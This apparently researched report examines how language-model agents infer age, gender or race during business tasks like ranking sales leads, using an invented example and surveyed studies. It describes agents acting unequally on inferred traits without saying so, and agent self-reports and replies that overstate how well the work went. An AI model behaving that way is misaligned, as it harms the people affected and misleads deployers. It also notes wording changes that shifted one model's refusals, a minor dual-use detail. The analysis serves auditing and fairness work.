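# Unprompted demographic inference by language model agents in business tasks

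## What is unprompted demographic inference, and what would it look like in a business task?

Demographic inference means using cues such as a name, an address, past purchases or writing style to assign an age, gender, race or similar trait to a person who has not stated it. Language models can do this, and sometimes a business wants them to. The inference is unprompted when nobody asked for it and the work did not need it. Unprompted inference matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several steps with tools such as files, code, email or an advertising account. The deployer is the business that sets an agent to work and writes its instructions.

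Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish inference from memory. An agent that copies a customer's job title from a file only repeats what someone entered, but if it concludes from the job title that the customer is a man in his fifties, it has added information the customer never gave.

### An invented example: 200 sales leads

The following case is invented. A company that sells office furniture gives an agent a file of 200 sales leads, people who might buy. Each row holds a name, a postcode, a job title and a purchase history. The agent has to rank the leads by how likely they are to buy, write to the top 20, and set up an ad campaign to find more people like them. Neither the file nor the instructions mention age, gender or race. An attribution could still get in at several points:

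- The agent begins an email "Dear Ms Rossi". The file lists only "Andrea Rossi", and in Italy Andrea is usually a man's name.
- To rank the leads, the agent writes a short script, and the script creates a column called "gender" by looking up first names.
- Before drafting the ads, the agent writes a profile of the typical buyer and calls her "Sarah, 34".
- In the campaign settings it types an age range of 25 to 44, in a field that it could have left open.
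- Someone changes the first name on one row from Claire to Fatima and touches nothing else. The lead falls from 12th place to 31st, so she no longer gets a letter.

The "Ms", the gender column, Sarah and the age range are stated inferences because each is written down somewhere, if only in code that the deployer never opens. Fatima's fall looks like a silent inference, one that changes what the agent does but appears nowhere in its output. The stakes also differ considerably. A wrong "Ms" annoys Mr Rossi, while the age range keeps everyone over 44 from seeing the ad without their ever knowing it.

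The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected traits, which include age, gender and race. Deleting these traits from the file may not remove all the information about them, because other columns can serve as proxies. A proxy is a permitted piece of information that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated. For example, a postcode can stand in for race, a first name for gender, and twenty years of purchases for age. A company may also use postcodes for other reasons, such as calculating delivery costs, and the law has its own rules for distinguishing such uses from covert uses of race.

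Changing Claire to Fatima is a paired test, in which the tester runs the same case twice, changes only a demographic cue, and compares the results. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a 28-year-old accountant with no record, arrested with two grams of marijuana, for whom a model must recommend diversion, probation or prison. He is named James Smith in one version and Jamal Washington in the other, and every other word is the same. A single pair is weak evidence because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so testers use many names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, used 400 first names in ten groups by ethnicity and gender and compared every group with every other. It also cautions that finding no significant difference does not make a model neutral.

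### Could infer, represents, states, acts

Arguments about this subject tend to slide between four claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | In the 200-lead task | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model could infer the trait | It would give a gender for Andrea Rossi if someone asked | Ask, and score the answers |
| The model represents the trait | Activity inside the network tracks a gender while the model reads Rossi's row | Measure that activity during the task itself |
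| The agent states the trait | "Ms", the gender column, "Sarah, 34", the age range | Read the emails, code, notes and tool settings |
| The agent acts on the trait | A lead's rank depends on the gender or ethnicity that the name suggests | Paired tests |

There is little doubt that language models can infer at least gender. GPT models that saw only the names on 263 X profiles got gender right 94% of the time, but age group only 35%, according to *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). However, a model may not use what it infers. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models generally recognise a speaker's gender reliably but struggle to adapt their answers to it, even though the same models adapted readily when told the gender outright.

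Evidence about internal representation has a different gap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation, and traces neurons linked to gender. In one case, an artificial user writes about the gym and lifting heavy weights. The researchers then begin the model's reply with a Wikipedia-style information box that breaks off where the gender belongs. They had a good reason to force the answer, because the tracing method works backwards from an output. But the experiment leaves open whether those neurons have any effect when the model is writing a training plan. The lead file is a further step away, because Andrea Rossi is one of the people listed in the spreadsheet, not the user.

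What a model states also depends heavily on what it was asked to do. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic markers, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told them to guess the author's traits. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. For the cruise question, one model guessed a white, urban, well-off, well-educated woman and gave a reason for each trait. These are poor results, but the experiment measures how readily a model guesses when told to, and the 200-lead agent has had no such instruction.

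*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) comes closer to testing volunteered statements. The study gave 12 models three facts about a person and then an ordinary request, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged every claim in the answers. On average, 41.6% of the claims were over-inference, meaning they went beyond what the evidence supported. That figure covers every kind of detail, including taste in music, and nobody can describe an unseen apartment without making things up, so it is not a rate of demographic guessing. For a deployer, the more useful result is that the models that reported the least over-inference in their own answers tended to be the ones the judge rated worst. The correlation is shaky with only 12 models, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it assumed.

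What an agent writes does not always match what it does. Sarah may appear in the agent's notes without affecting its actions. A faultless email can also accompany a bad action, and there is evidence of this from business software, though not about demographics. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested sixteen agent systems on simulated customer-record tasks and counted 650 runs in which the reply to the customer passed but the work as a whole failed. One agent gave an acceptable reply after putting the same $15.50 checkout through twice. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the letters to the top 20 would miss the campaign settings.

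The standard example of the action itself is an AI travel agent that books a two-stop flight instead of a direct one because of a stereotype about what the customer will pay, and never mentions the assumption. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* to introduce a collection of 506 everyday scenarios in which a model's choices differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each group and choose between two reasonable actions. When the choice was between a formal and an informal way to contact someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. This study differs from the lead file in two ways. The researchers assigned the traits, so the model had nothing to infer.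 They also searched for disparities, discarding scenarios that showed none and trying again, so the 506 cases don't measure how often an agent behaves this way.

There is more closely related evidence for the gender column. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, asked ten models to write prediction code for tasks such as credit scoring and let them choose which attributes to use. The code included sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age in about 88% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B was selective, keeping 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of the deliberately irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour. An agent that behaved the same way would use a gender column if it had one. But the experiment supplied the sensitive attributes, whereas the 200-lead agent would have to decide to create the gender column itself.

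Conversely, if Fatima drops 19 places, the name has affected the ranking, and that alone may be enough to worry the deployer, but it does not show that the model formed any view of her ethnicity. The speech models' answers, for example, shifted towards a child's needs when the input was speech, whether or not the speaker was a child.

### When is an inference unprompted?

The answer depends on the instructions as much as on the output, and it comes in degrees.

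At one end, the user requests the inference. Suppose the furniture company worries that its ranking disadvantages Black customers and asks the agent to check. The file has no race column, so the agent has to estimate race, perhaps with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard method that uses surname and place of residence. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes several recruitment software providers that predicted applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from the name alone, to monitor their tools for bias. The ICO's audits did not cover generative AI. The ICO thought the guesses were too inaccurate for this purpose, and providers often made them without a lawful basis. An inference that the user requests is not unprompted, but it may still be a bad idea.

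A task may also require a trait that nobody has mentioned. For example, the French railway has women-only sleeper compartments, according to Particle News's summary of a dispute over the railway's booking site. An agent booking a berth in one has to know the passenger's gender, but it can ask instead of guessing.

That dispute also shows how strictly one can read "needed". The site, SNCF Connect, made every customer choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The court found that a title is not objectively indispensable for selling a train ticket, because the company could use a generic greeting instead (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). The case concerned titles that customers had to supply, not titles that software guessed, but the reasoning also fits Mr Rossi, since "Dear Andrea Rossi" would have been enough.

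An incidental attribution is one that the task does not need but that comes with the usual way of doing it. Sarah is an example if the deployer asked for a buyer profile, because such profiles conventionally include a name and an age. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) examined 83 prompts people had written to generate such profiles and found that demographic details made up 52% of the information specified, with age the most common. An agent that calls its typical buyer "Sarah, 34" is following this convention. The age is still unprompted, since a profile can describe what buyers want without saying how old they are, but the request made it likely enough that the deployer should not be surprised.

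The far end consists of attributions that the deployer neither requested nor needed, and that no convention of the task explains. The gender column is the clearest example, and the age range is another if the deployer set no limit on who should see the ads.

The same words can fall at different points depending on the task. If the company's template opens "Dear Mr/Ms", the agent's "Ms" is incidental, but without the template it is the agent's own addition. An attribution can also be used later for another purpose. The maker of one of the recruitment tools inferred gender and ethnicity from names and profiles, then let recruiters filter candidates in or out by the result. Similarly, Sarah's age does no harm in a profile, but it could if the agent reads its own notes when setting up the campaign and turns 34 into a target range of "25 to 44".

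### Why the question arises now

A model's wrong guess about someone in a chat produces only a wrong sentence, but an agent with write access can put that guess into a customer record or an advertising account. Businesses have begun to give agents this access. In customer-record tests that Banerjee and colleagues published on December 2, 2026, the best system completed 83.6% of 555 tasks exactly as instructed. Ranking sales leads is another real use. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the carmaker Li Auto that scores leads from customer records and logs of past conversations.

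Advertising has been the quickest to adopt agents. *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X gave outside agents 23 tools for its ad accounts, ten of which can change the accounts. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced ads that a business can create with a few prompts, and a link to HubSpot, a customer-record company. *Supermetrics lets Claude build ad campaigns on 6 platforms, paused by default* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November over 6,000 customers had used a connector that now lets Claude build campaigns on six platforms. Agents still often got date ranges and account filters wrong when *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real analysis requests from an advertising platform. *AD-Bench* did not test audience settings, but an age range is a similar kind of setting.

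In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists unintended inference of special category data, a legal class that includes ethnic origin and health, as a novel risk. The chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* adds that an agent may infer such data and use it in a decision even when its purpose is unrelated to that data. The ICO is warning about what could happen, not reporting findings from live systems. The people concerned may well mind. Monteiro and colleagues interviewed 18 ChatGPT users, who were mostly curious about what a model could infer from their chats but markedly less comfortable with advertisers using those inferences.

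Both the X tools and the Supermetrics connector leave a new campaign paused until a person approves it. This protects against an agent spending money by mistake, but it is less likely to catch the age range. Whoever opens the furniture company's draft will see "25 to 44" in a form where marketing staff enter age ranges every day, with nothing to show that this one came from Sarah.

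## How does a model arrive at someone's age, gender or race, and why would it do so unasked?

Names, addresses and purchases are clues to age, gender and race because some are more common in one group than another. A surname may be common among Black Americans and rare among Asian Americans, and most neighbourhoods have an uneven racial mix. BISG, the standard American method for estimating race, uses these differences to calculate a probability. A language model's training text contains many of the same differences, so BISG is a good way to see how much a cue can reveal, even though nobody writes such a formula into the model.

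### The arithmetic of a surname and a postcode

BISG applies Bayes' rule to two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with a given surname who belong to a given race. P(place | race) is the share of everyone of that race who live in a given place. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each race is the product of its two figures divided by the sum of the products for all races.

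Suppose the furniture company's leads are American and one of them has the surname Parker. The figures are invented.

| Race | Share of all Parkers | People in this postcode, per 10,000 of that race nationwide | Product | Estimate for this Parker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Black | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Other | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |

A person named Parker is probably White, judging by surname alone. Adding the postcode makes Black the more likely category, because in this example a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live there. Software that records only the most likely category will label every Parker in the postcode Black and, on these figures, be wrong about four in ten of them.

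If Parker moves to a postcode that houses 4 in every 10,000 White Americans and 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans, the estimate becomes 83% White, though only the address has changed. The same weakness appears in real data. Dasanaike (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* that BISG systematically misclassifies members of minorities as White when they live in wealthier neighbourhoods. The formula also assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each race, but Asian Americans called Nguyen and Asian Americans called Patel don't live in the same places in the same proportions.

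Gender can be inferred the same way, from birth records of first names instead of census tables of surnames. First names also give some idea of age, because they go in and out of fashion.

### How accurate are language models?

Training text often mentions people's full names close to their ethnicity, religion or nationality, and a language model can learn the association. Dasanaike gave six models the names and counties of voters in Florida and North Carolina, where the voter files record the race each voter reported. The samples had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

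That comparison favoured the models, which were given full names while BISG was given only surnames. An October follow-up, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), gave BISG the first and middle names too, and the gap in Florida narrowed to 83.8% against 78.0% for BISG. The models' remaining advantage was largest for Black and Asian voters. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified 82% of Florida's Black voters, while this version of BISG identified 67%.

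The follow-up also suggests that deleting the postcode column is unlikely to solve the problem for deployers. Gemini's accuracy in Florida dropped by one percentage point without the county and by almost eight without the first name.

Newer or more capable models don't reliably do better. Thirty of 35 models beat the surname-and-county version of BISG in all four states tested, but at the lowest reasoning settings only one beat the fuller version in all four. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state. Extra reasoning sometimes sharply reduced accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% of voters right with reasoning off, but with high reasoning it labelled 91% of a balanced sample White and got 33% right. Accuracy also depends on how distinctive the names are. When Gemini guessed the religious sect of Lebanese voters, it was right for 97% of the Armenian Orthodox, whose names are distinctive,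 and for 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names overlap with those of other sects.

Purchases are a weaker cue than names. Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Wears Prada*, gave five models the Amazon histories of 3,449 Americans, averaging 272 items each, and asked whether each buyer was male or female. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, because the two groups were about equal in size.

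The models mostly gave stereotypes as their reasons, associating tools, electronics and car parts with men, and cosmetics and household goods with women. Some of these stereotypes didn't match the actual customers. Women in the data bought more vehicle lift kits and DVD players than men did, yet all the models associated both products with men. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered the F1 scores by less than 0.01 on average, but it changed some individual answers. Gemma 3 originally called one man female because of his shoes, sunglasses, trousers and fragrances. Under the new instruction, it correctly called him male, partly because he had bought more trousers than skirts.

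Even the ads people see give clues to their age and gender, because platforms show different ads to different groups. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash profile 891 Australian Facebook users from the ads in their feeds. It got gender right for about 75% of them and picked the right one of seven age brackets for 41%, with an average error of less than one bracket. With ads from only a single browsing session, gender accuracy fell to 59%. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 reached 76% for gender and six human judges averaged 74%, although the judges saw the ads themselves and the models read descriptions of them. The study did not test race.

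### Refusals depend on the wording

A model that can make the inference may still decline to. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked three models for the race of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91% of those who had reported one of the four main categories. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half, refused outright for 21% and left most of the rest as "Unknown". It was right about 89% of the voters it labelled, but partly because it skipped the hard ones. A conventional name classifier that labelled only the half it was most confident about was right 94% of the time.

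Haiku left 75% of Black voters without a label, compared with 68% of White voters, 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. A missing label is therefore a clue to race, and the estimates improved when the researchers combined Haiku's outputs, including the refusals, with BISG.

Small changes in wording had large effects on how often Haiku assigned a label. On a test set of 200 voters, it labelled 50% under the basic instruction. Adding a message that the results were for aggregate research raised this to 82%, while asking for "ethnic or cultural background" with categories such as "European-descent" lowered it to 1%. In a gender test using 200 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, many of them shared by men and women, Haiku labelled 8% under the basic instruction. When asked which gender each name is more commonly associated with, it labelled all of them, but only 55% correctly,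 barely better than chance.

Pipal and colleagues did not test agents, but that last result bears on the gender column in the 200-lead task. Haiku's reluctance disappeared when it was asked which gender a name usually goes with, and a script that looks up first names relies on the same association. If an agent refuses to answer "What race is this customer?", the deployer still knows little about what it will do in code.

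The researchers in all these experiments asked for the trait, so the results show what a model can supply when asked, not why an agent would supply it unasked. There are at least five possible reasons it might.

### Text prediction fills in missing details

A language model writes by giving every possible next word (more exactly, word fragment) a probability and choosing among the likely ones. It learned these probabilities from text whose authors usually knew the gender of the people they were writing about. Suppose the agent has written "Dear" and the next item is a title or a name. If most business letters in the training text use a title, the agent is likely to use one too, and it then has to choose which. Andrea is usually a woman's name in English text, so the agent writes "Ms". On this account, the agent gave Rossi a gender because the usual way of continuing the letter required one,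 without ever setting out to determine it.

There is good evidence that these probabilities track real demographics. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models the question "Is [name] male or female?" with 470 first names and measured the probability of "female" as the next word. The probability rose with the real share of women among people with that name. But this question asks about gender directly, and the explanation needs a case in which the model makes the inference during some other task.

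*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated users who never stated their background but asked for advice about stereotypically Asian interests, such as miso soup. When one of these users then asked for a story about attending "a cultural festival from my culture", Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The user hadn't named a culture, and the model could have asked which one they meant or kept the festival vague. Across the whole experiment, answers to indirect requests like this shifted significantly towards the stereotyped group for some groups and models, but not all.

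When the cues are weak, a model often guesses the majority group. Dasanaike found that models tend to over-predict the largest group in places where naming patterns overlap. An agent drafting ads would have the same tendency when it invents a "typical" customer, and that customer may reflect the training text more than the people in the deployer's file.

If this explanation is right, unprompted attributions should be most common in formats with a slot for them, such as the salutation of a letter, the name and age in a buyer profile, or the age field in an ad campaign. A plain list of 200 ranked rows has no such slot, so text prediction alone does not explain why Fatima would fall from 12th place to 31st.

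### Internal estimates of gender and race

A cue can also affect the model's internal state without appearing in the text the model writes. As a model reads, it converts each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, that it uses in later steps of its calculation. Researchers look for traits in these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict, say, the user's gender from the activations alone.

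Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on three small open models, using introductions in which the simulated user either stated a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or stated none, so that the probes could also return "no information". They then ran 14,000 scripted conversations in which the user asked for advice about six items in turn. Some items were neutral, such as bread or watching films, and others came from lists of stereotypes.

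The probe of Gemma 2 9B's activations classified 98.8% of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of users with neutral interests. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Yet when these users asked "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another gender, Llama's probe returned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

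Gemma's 98.8% is too large a shift to dismiss, but these results have two weaknesses. First, the researchers took each reading by inserting the words "I think the race of this user is" and measuring the activations at that point, which comes close to asking the model for the user's race. The models may not compute the same estimate while recommending soup. Second, the probes were erratic when a conversation contained little evidence about the user. In neutral conversations, they tended to classify Llama's and Gemma's users as children.

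When the researchers pushed the models' activations in the direction that the probe associates with a group, the models became more likely to mention that group in their answers. This shows that activations of this kind can affect the output, but not that they affect every output or have a large effect.

The gender and occupation study is closer to the lead file, because it concerns people named in a text rather than the user. An and colleagues took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", found the direction along which the activations for each pair differ most, and measured how far each of their 470 first names lay along it. They placed the names in ordinary Wikipedia sentences, without any question about gender. A name's position still reflected how many of its real bearers are women, and that position alone could be used to classify names as male or female with 68% to 81% accuracy,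 depending on the model.

Occupations mentioned in the surrounding text also moved the name, with "nurse" shifting it in the female direction and "comedian" in the male direction. If larger models work the same way, the job title in Andrea Rossi's row would shift the agent's estimate of Rossi's gender before the agent wrote anything.

How the agent would then use the estimate is much less certain. The researchers swapped first names in short biographies and had the models predict each person's occupation. Feminine names often raised the predicted probability of jobs held mostly by women, but the link between a model's internal representation of a name's gender and its biased prediction was too weak to detect bias reliably.

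### Training that may reward a good guess

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on ratings of its answers. Suppose a user asks for birthday present ideas for a colleague, and the model correctly guesses that the colleague is a woman in her fifties. The suggestions suit her, the rater gives them a high score, and training strengthens whatever produced the guess. Because the rater sees only the list of presents, a wrong guess lowers the score only if it leads to an obviously bad suggestion.

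The training that follows text prediction could plausibly reward a model for guessing a user's demographics. Neplenbroek and colleagues observe that knowing these demographics can improve personalisation, but they did not test whether training rewards a model for guessing them. They used only models that had already been through this later training, so they could not separate its effects from those of text prediction.

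The other study suggests that a model does not need such training to estimate gender from a first name. Three of the four models that An and colleagues examined had been through it. The fourth, OLMo-7B, was a base model, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The position of first names along its gender direction still separated male from female names better than in any of the others.

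Developers' safety training also discourages a model from naming someone's race, which probably contributes to Haiku's refusals. If training on ratings rewards correct guesses, a model trained in both ways might learn to use a trait without mentioning it. That would match the gap between the probes and the direct answers in *Reading Between the Prompts*. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to estimate the trait through text prediction and safety training suppresses the statement, without anyone having rewarded a guess. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the same model before and after training on ratings, or check whether raters prefer answers that contain a correct guess.

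### Pressure to predict

The fourth explanation comes from a legal paper, Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), and applies to any system optimised to predict an outcome. Suppose a protected trait helps to predict the outcome, but the law or the deployer withholds it, and the remaining data contain no more direct measure of whatever makes it predictive. The system will then give weight to other variables correlated with the trait, because they improve its predictions. If someone removes the obvious proxies, it will rely on less obvious ones. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any concept of gender or race.

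For the 200 leads, suppose for illustration that 12% of women and 6% of men on such lists buy something, and that the agent has last year's sales and everyone's first name but not their gender. The agent fits a model that predicts the purchase rate for each name. If *w* is the share of women among people with a given name, and the name makes no other difference, the expected rate is 12% × *w* + 6% × (1 − *w*), or 6% + 6% × *w*.

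| First name | Women among people with the name | Expected purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claire | 99% | 11.9% |
| Robin | 50% | 9.0% |
| James | 1% | 6.1% |

Ranking names by purchase rate now gives the same order as ranking them by how female they are. Anyone with the scores could use the formula to recover *w* for every name, even though the sales data did not include gender. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, where an effect of the missing variable appears to be an effect of the name.

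In the example, if half the leads are women, 20 letters to leads picked at random would bring in 1.8 sales on average, and 20 letters to women would bring in 2.4. The optimiser would therefore gain an average of 0.6 of a sale by sending no letters to men.

The condition about direct measures matters a great deal. Suppose the gap exists because office managers order furniture: 15% of them buy, compared with 3% of everyone else, whatever their gender. If 75% of the women on the list and 25% of the men are office managers, the purchase rates are the same as before, 12% and 6%. But if the file includes job titles, first names no longer improve the prediction, and a male office manager ranks as high as a female one. More women than men will still reach the top of the list, because more of them are office managers, but the ranking no longer uses names as a substitute for gender.

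*Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020) counts the use of a neutral trait as proxy discrimination only if the trait disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful because it correlates with the protected characteristic. One of its examples is a car insurer that considers whether someone shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there has no bearing on how people drive, and the information helps predict claims only because it indicates gender.

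How far the argument applies to an agent depends on how the agent does the ranking. If it writes code that fits a model to past sales, the argument applies in full, as it would to any statistical model. If it reads the 200 rows and orders them itself, the argument applies only by analogy, because nobody has optimised the agent on this company's sales. It might still use first names as a proxy, but it would be relying on associations from its training text, which may not match the company's customers. For example, a model fitted to the Amazon data would have learned that women bought more vehicle lift kits, while the language models followed the stereotype.

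### Preferences that arise from feedback

The explanations so far all start from differences between groups, real or stereotyped. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, showed that a model can come to treat groups differently even when there is no difference between them. They adapted a psychology game in which the player fills jobs in an imaginary city. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and one applicant from each of four made-up groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player picks an applicant and immediately finds out whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

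The researchers measured how segregated the groups became by job type. Their index is 0 when every group is spread evenly over the four job types and 2 when each group does only one type. Fair random assignment over 40 rounds gives 0.25, because small samples are uneven by chance. Human players averaged 0.84. The most advanced models in the test averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

Suppose the first doctor the model hires is a Tufa. The hire will probably succeed, and the model then has one good Tufa doctor and no information about Weki doctors, so it hires another Tufa. Any way of filling the 40 jobs brings 36 successes on average, so continuing to hire only Tufa doctors doesn't lower the model's expected score.

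Different groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so the results can't be explained by a name like "Tufa" simply sounding right for a doctor. Newer and larger models separated the groups more, even though they tend to do better on a standard test of social bias. The effect also appeared when the researchers dropped the points system and replaced the jobs with resettling refugees and assigning conscripts to military camps.

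A business agent could meet similar conditions if it writes to leads in batches and sees who replies. A few early orders from one kind of customer might lead it to write mostly to that kind, and it would never find out whether the rest would have ordered too. But the game labels each applicant by group, while the lead file lists only names, so the agent would first have to sort the leads into groups. The experiment explains how a preference can form, but one of the other causes would have to explain where the groups come from.

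*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler error. The researchers described two communities of animals to nine models and 100 people. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. When asked to pick a teammate from one of the communities, people chose the smaller one 46% of the time, and the models chose it 15% of the time.

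The researchers treat 50% as the correct figure, but this is debatable because 18 good deeds out of 26 are slightly firmer evidence of good character than 9 out of 13, which gives a cautious player a small reason to prefer the larger community. Their follow-up tests on four of the models are more convincing. The preference mostly disappeared when both communities had the same number of deeds in the same proportions, but the models still usually chose the larger community when its record was slightly worse. Three of the four models did the same when choosing between two companies to invest in.

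An agent with this tendency would favour whichever group of customers appears most often in its file, even if that group were slightly less likely to buy. That could disadvantage a minority even if the agent held no stereotype about its members. As in the hiring game, though, the groups came with labels, so the model did not have to infer them.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The first explanation for how a model attributes age, gender or race to someone is that it forms internal estimates of these traits. Two teams measured such estimates directly in a total of six small open models, and one found that models estimated gender while processing ordinary sentences, without being asked to. Neither team measured the estimates in a large commercial model or showed that they affect a business task.

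Text prediction is almost as good an explanation. Models certainly write by predicting text, and that is the natural reason for a "Ms" or a "Sarah, 34". But the model computes its next word from the same activations that the probes read, so this explanation is hard to test separately, and the two causes are probably one process described in two ways.

The hiring game is the cleanest experiment, and it used large commercial models. It ranks third only because the researchers labelled the groups beforehand, so it explains unequal treatment better than it explains demographic inference. The study of illusory patterns adds some support, but it has the same limitation and a less reliable baseline.

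When an agent fits a script to sales data, the argument that pressure to predict leads to demographic inference follows from the arithmetic, and it would be the leading explanation. The argument is only an analogy when the agent ranks leads by reading them, so an auditor would want to know which method the agent used before relying on it.

The last explanation, that training rewards good guesses, is still a hypothesis. It may matter a great deal, particularly in products sold on personalisation.

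## When do models state a demographic trait that the task did not call for?

Models are most likely to state a person's gender, age or race when the kind of document they are writing usually includes it, as a meeting summary includes gendered pronouns. The evidence is strongest for gender, because researchers have counted gender assumptions in an ordinary office task that did not call for them. It is much weaker for age and race, because the studies that counted assumptions about those traits told the model to supply them.

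### Gender in meeting summaries

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on transcripts of invented meetings, such as three people discussing the launch of a soap brand. The transcripts specified the gender of some participants and left it open for others. Native speakers corrected the transcripts, paying special attention to the participants whose gender had to stay unclear. GPT-4o then summarised each meeting without any instruction about gender, and three native speakers of each language checked the summaries.

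In 70% of the summaries, averaged over 27 languages, the model assumed a gender that the transcript had not established. In 26% of them, it got a gender wrong.

Nobody had asked for anyone's gender, and a summary can leave it out. But the usual way of writing one involves assuming gender, and many languages make this harder to avoid than English does. In Spanish, for example, a summary that mentions a director has to use either *el director* or *la directora*. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to English, where "they" is always available. Still, instructions tailored to each language reduced the figure to 24%, so grammar did not require most of these assumptions.

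The sample was small, with 20 transcripts per language. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a current model may well do better. Still, of these experiments, this one is the closest to the work of the furniture company's agent. If that agent summarised a phone call with Andrea Rossi and wrote "she will decide in March" in the customer record, the next person to read the record could not tell that "she" was a guess.

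### Profiles of invented people

Marketing teams often ask for a persona, a profile of an invented typical customer. The model has to make up the details, and its choices show what it defaults to when it has almost no information.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test, with items such as "Are you a worrier?" From each set, the model had to write a biography and fill in fields that included age, gender and race.

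| Model | Female | Male | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The models received identical answers, so the differences between their descriptions come from the models. Given one set of answers from someone quiet who worries about mistakes at work, three models each described a White person: GPT-3.5 described Emily, 30; Llama 3.2 3B described John, 32; and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Sarah Thompson, 32, an accountant with Irish-American roots.

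The average ages the models gave fell between 28 and 32. GPT-4o had simulated the test answers by playing a population of students with an average age of about 19, so the models' ages were roughly ten years too high.

Changing a few answers could also greatly change the attributions. Six of the test's questions measure Psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The researchers changed these answers to give everyone the maximum score, so that each person would, for example, take drugs with strange effects and consider marriage old-fashioned. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o's profiles and from 3% to 97% in Claude's. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking a high score to being non-binary, and worry that the models are reproducing a harmful stereotype.

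The prompt required the models to fill in every field, so their answers show which traits a model picks when it has to pick, but provide little evidence of how often it would state one unasked.

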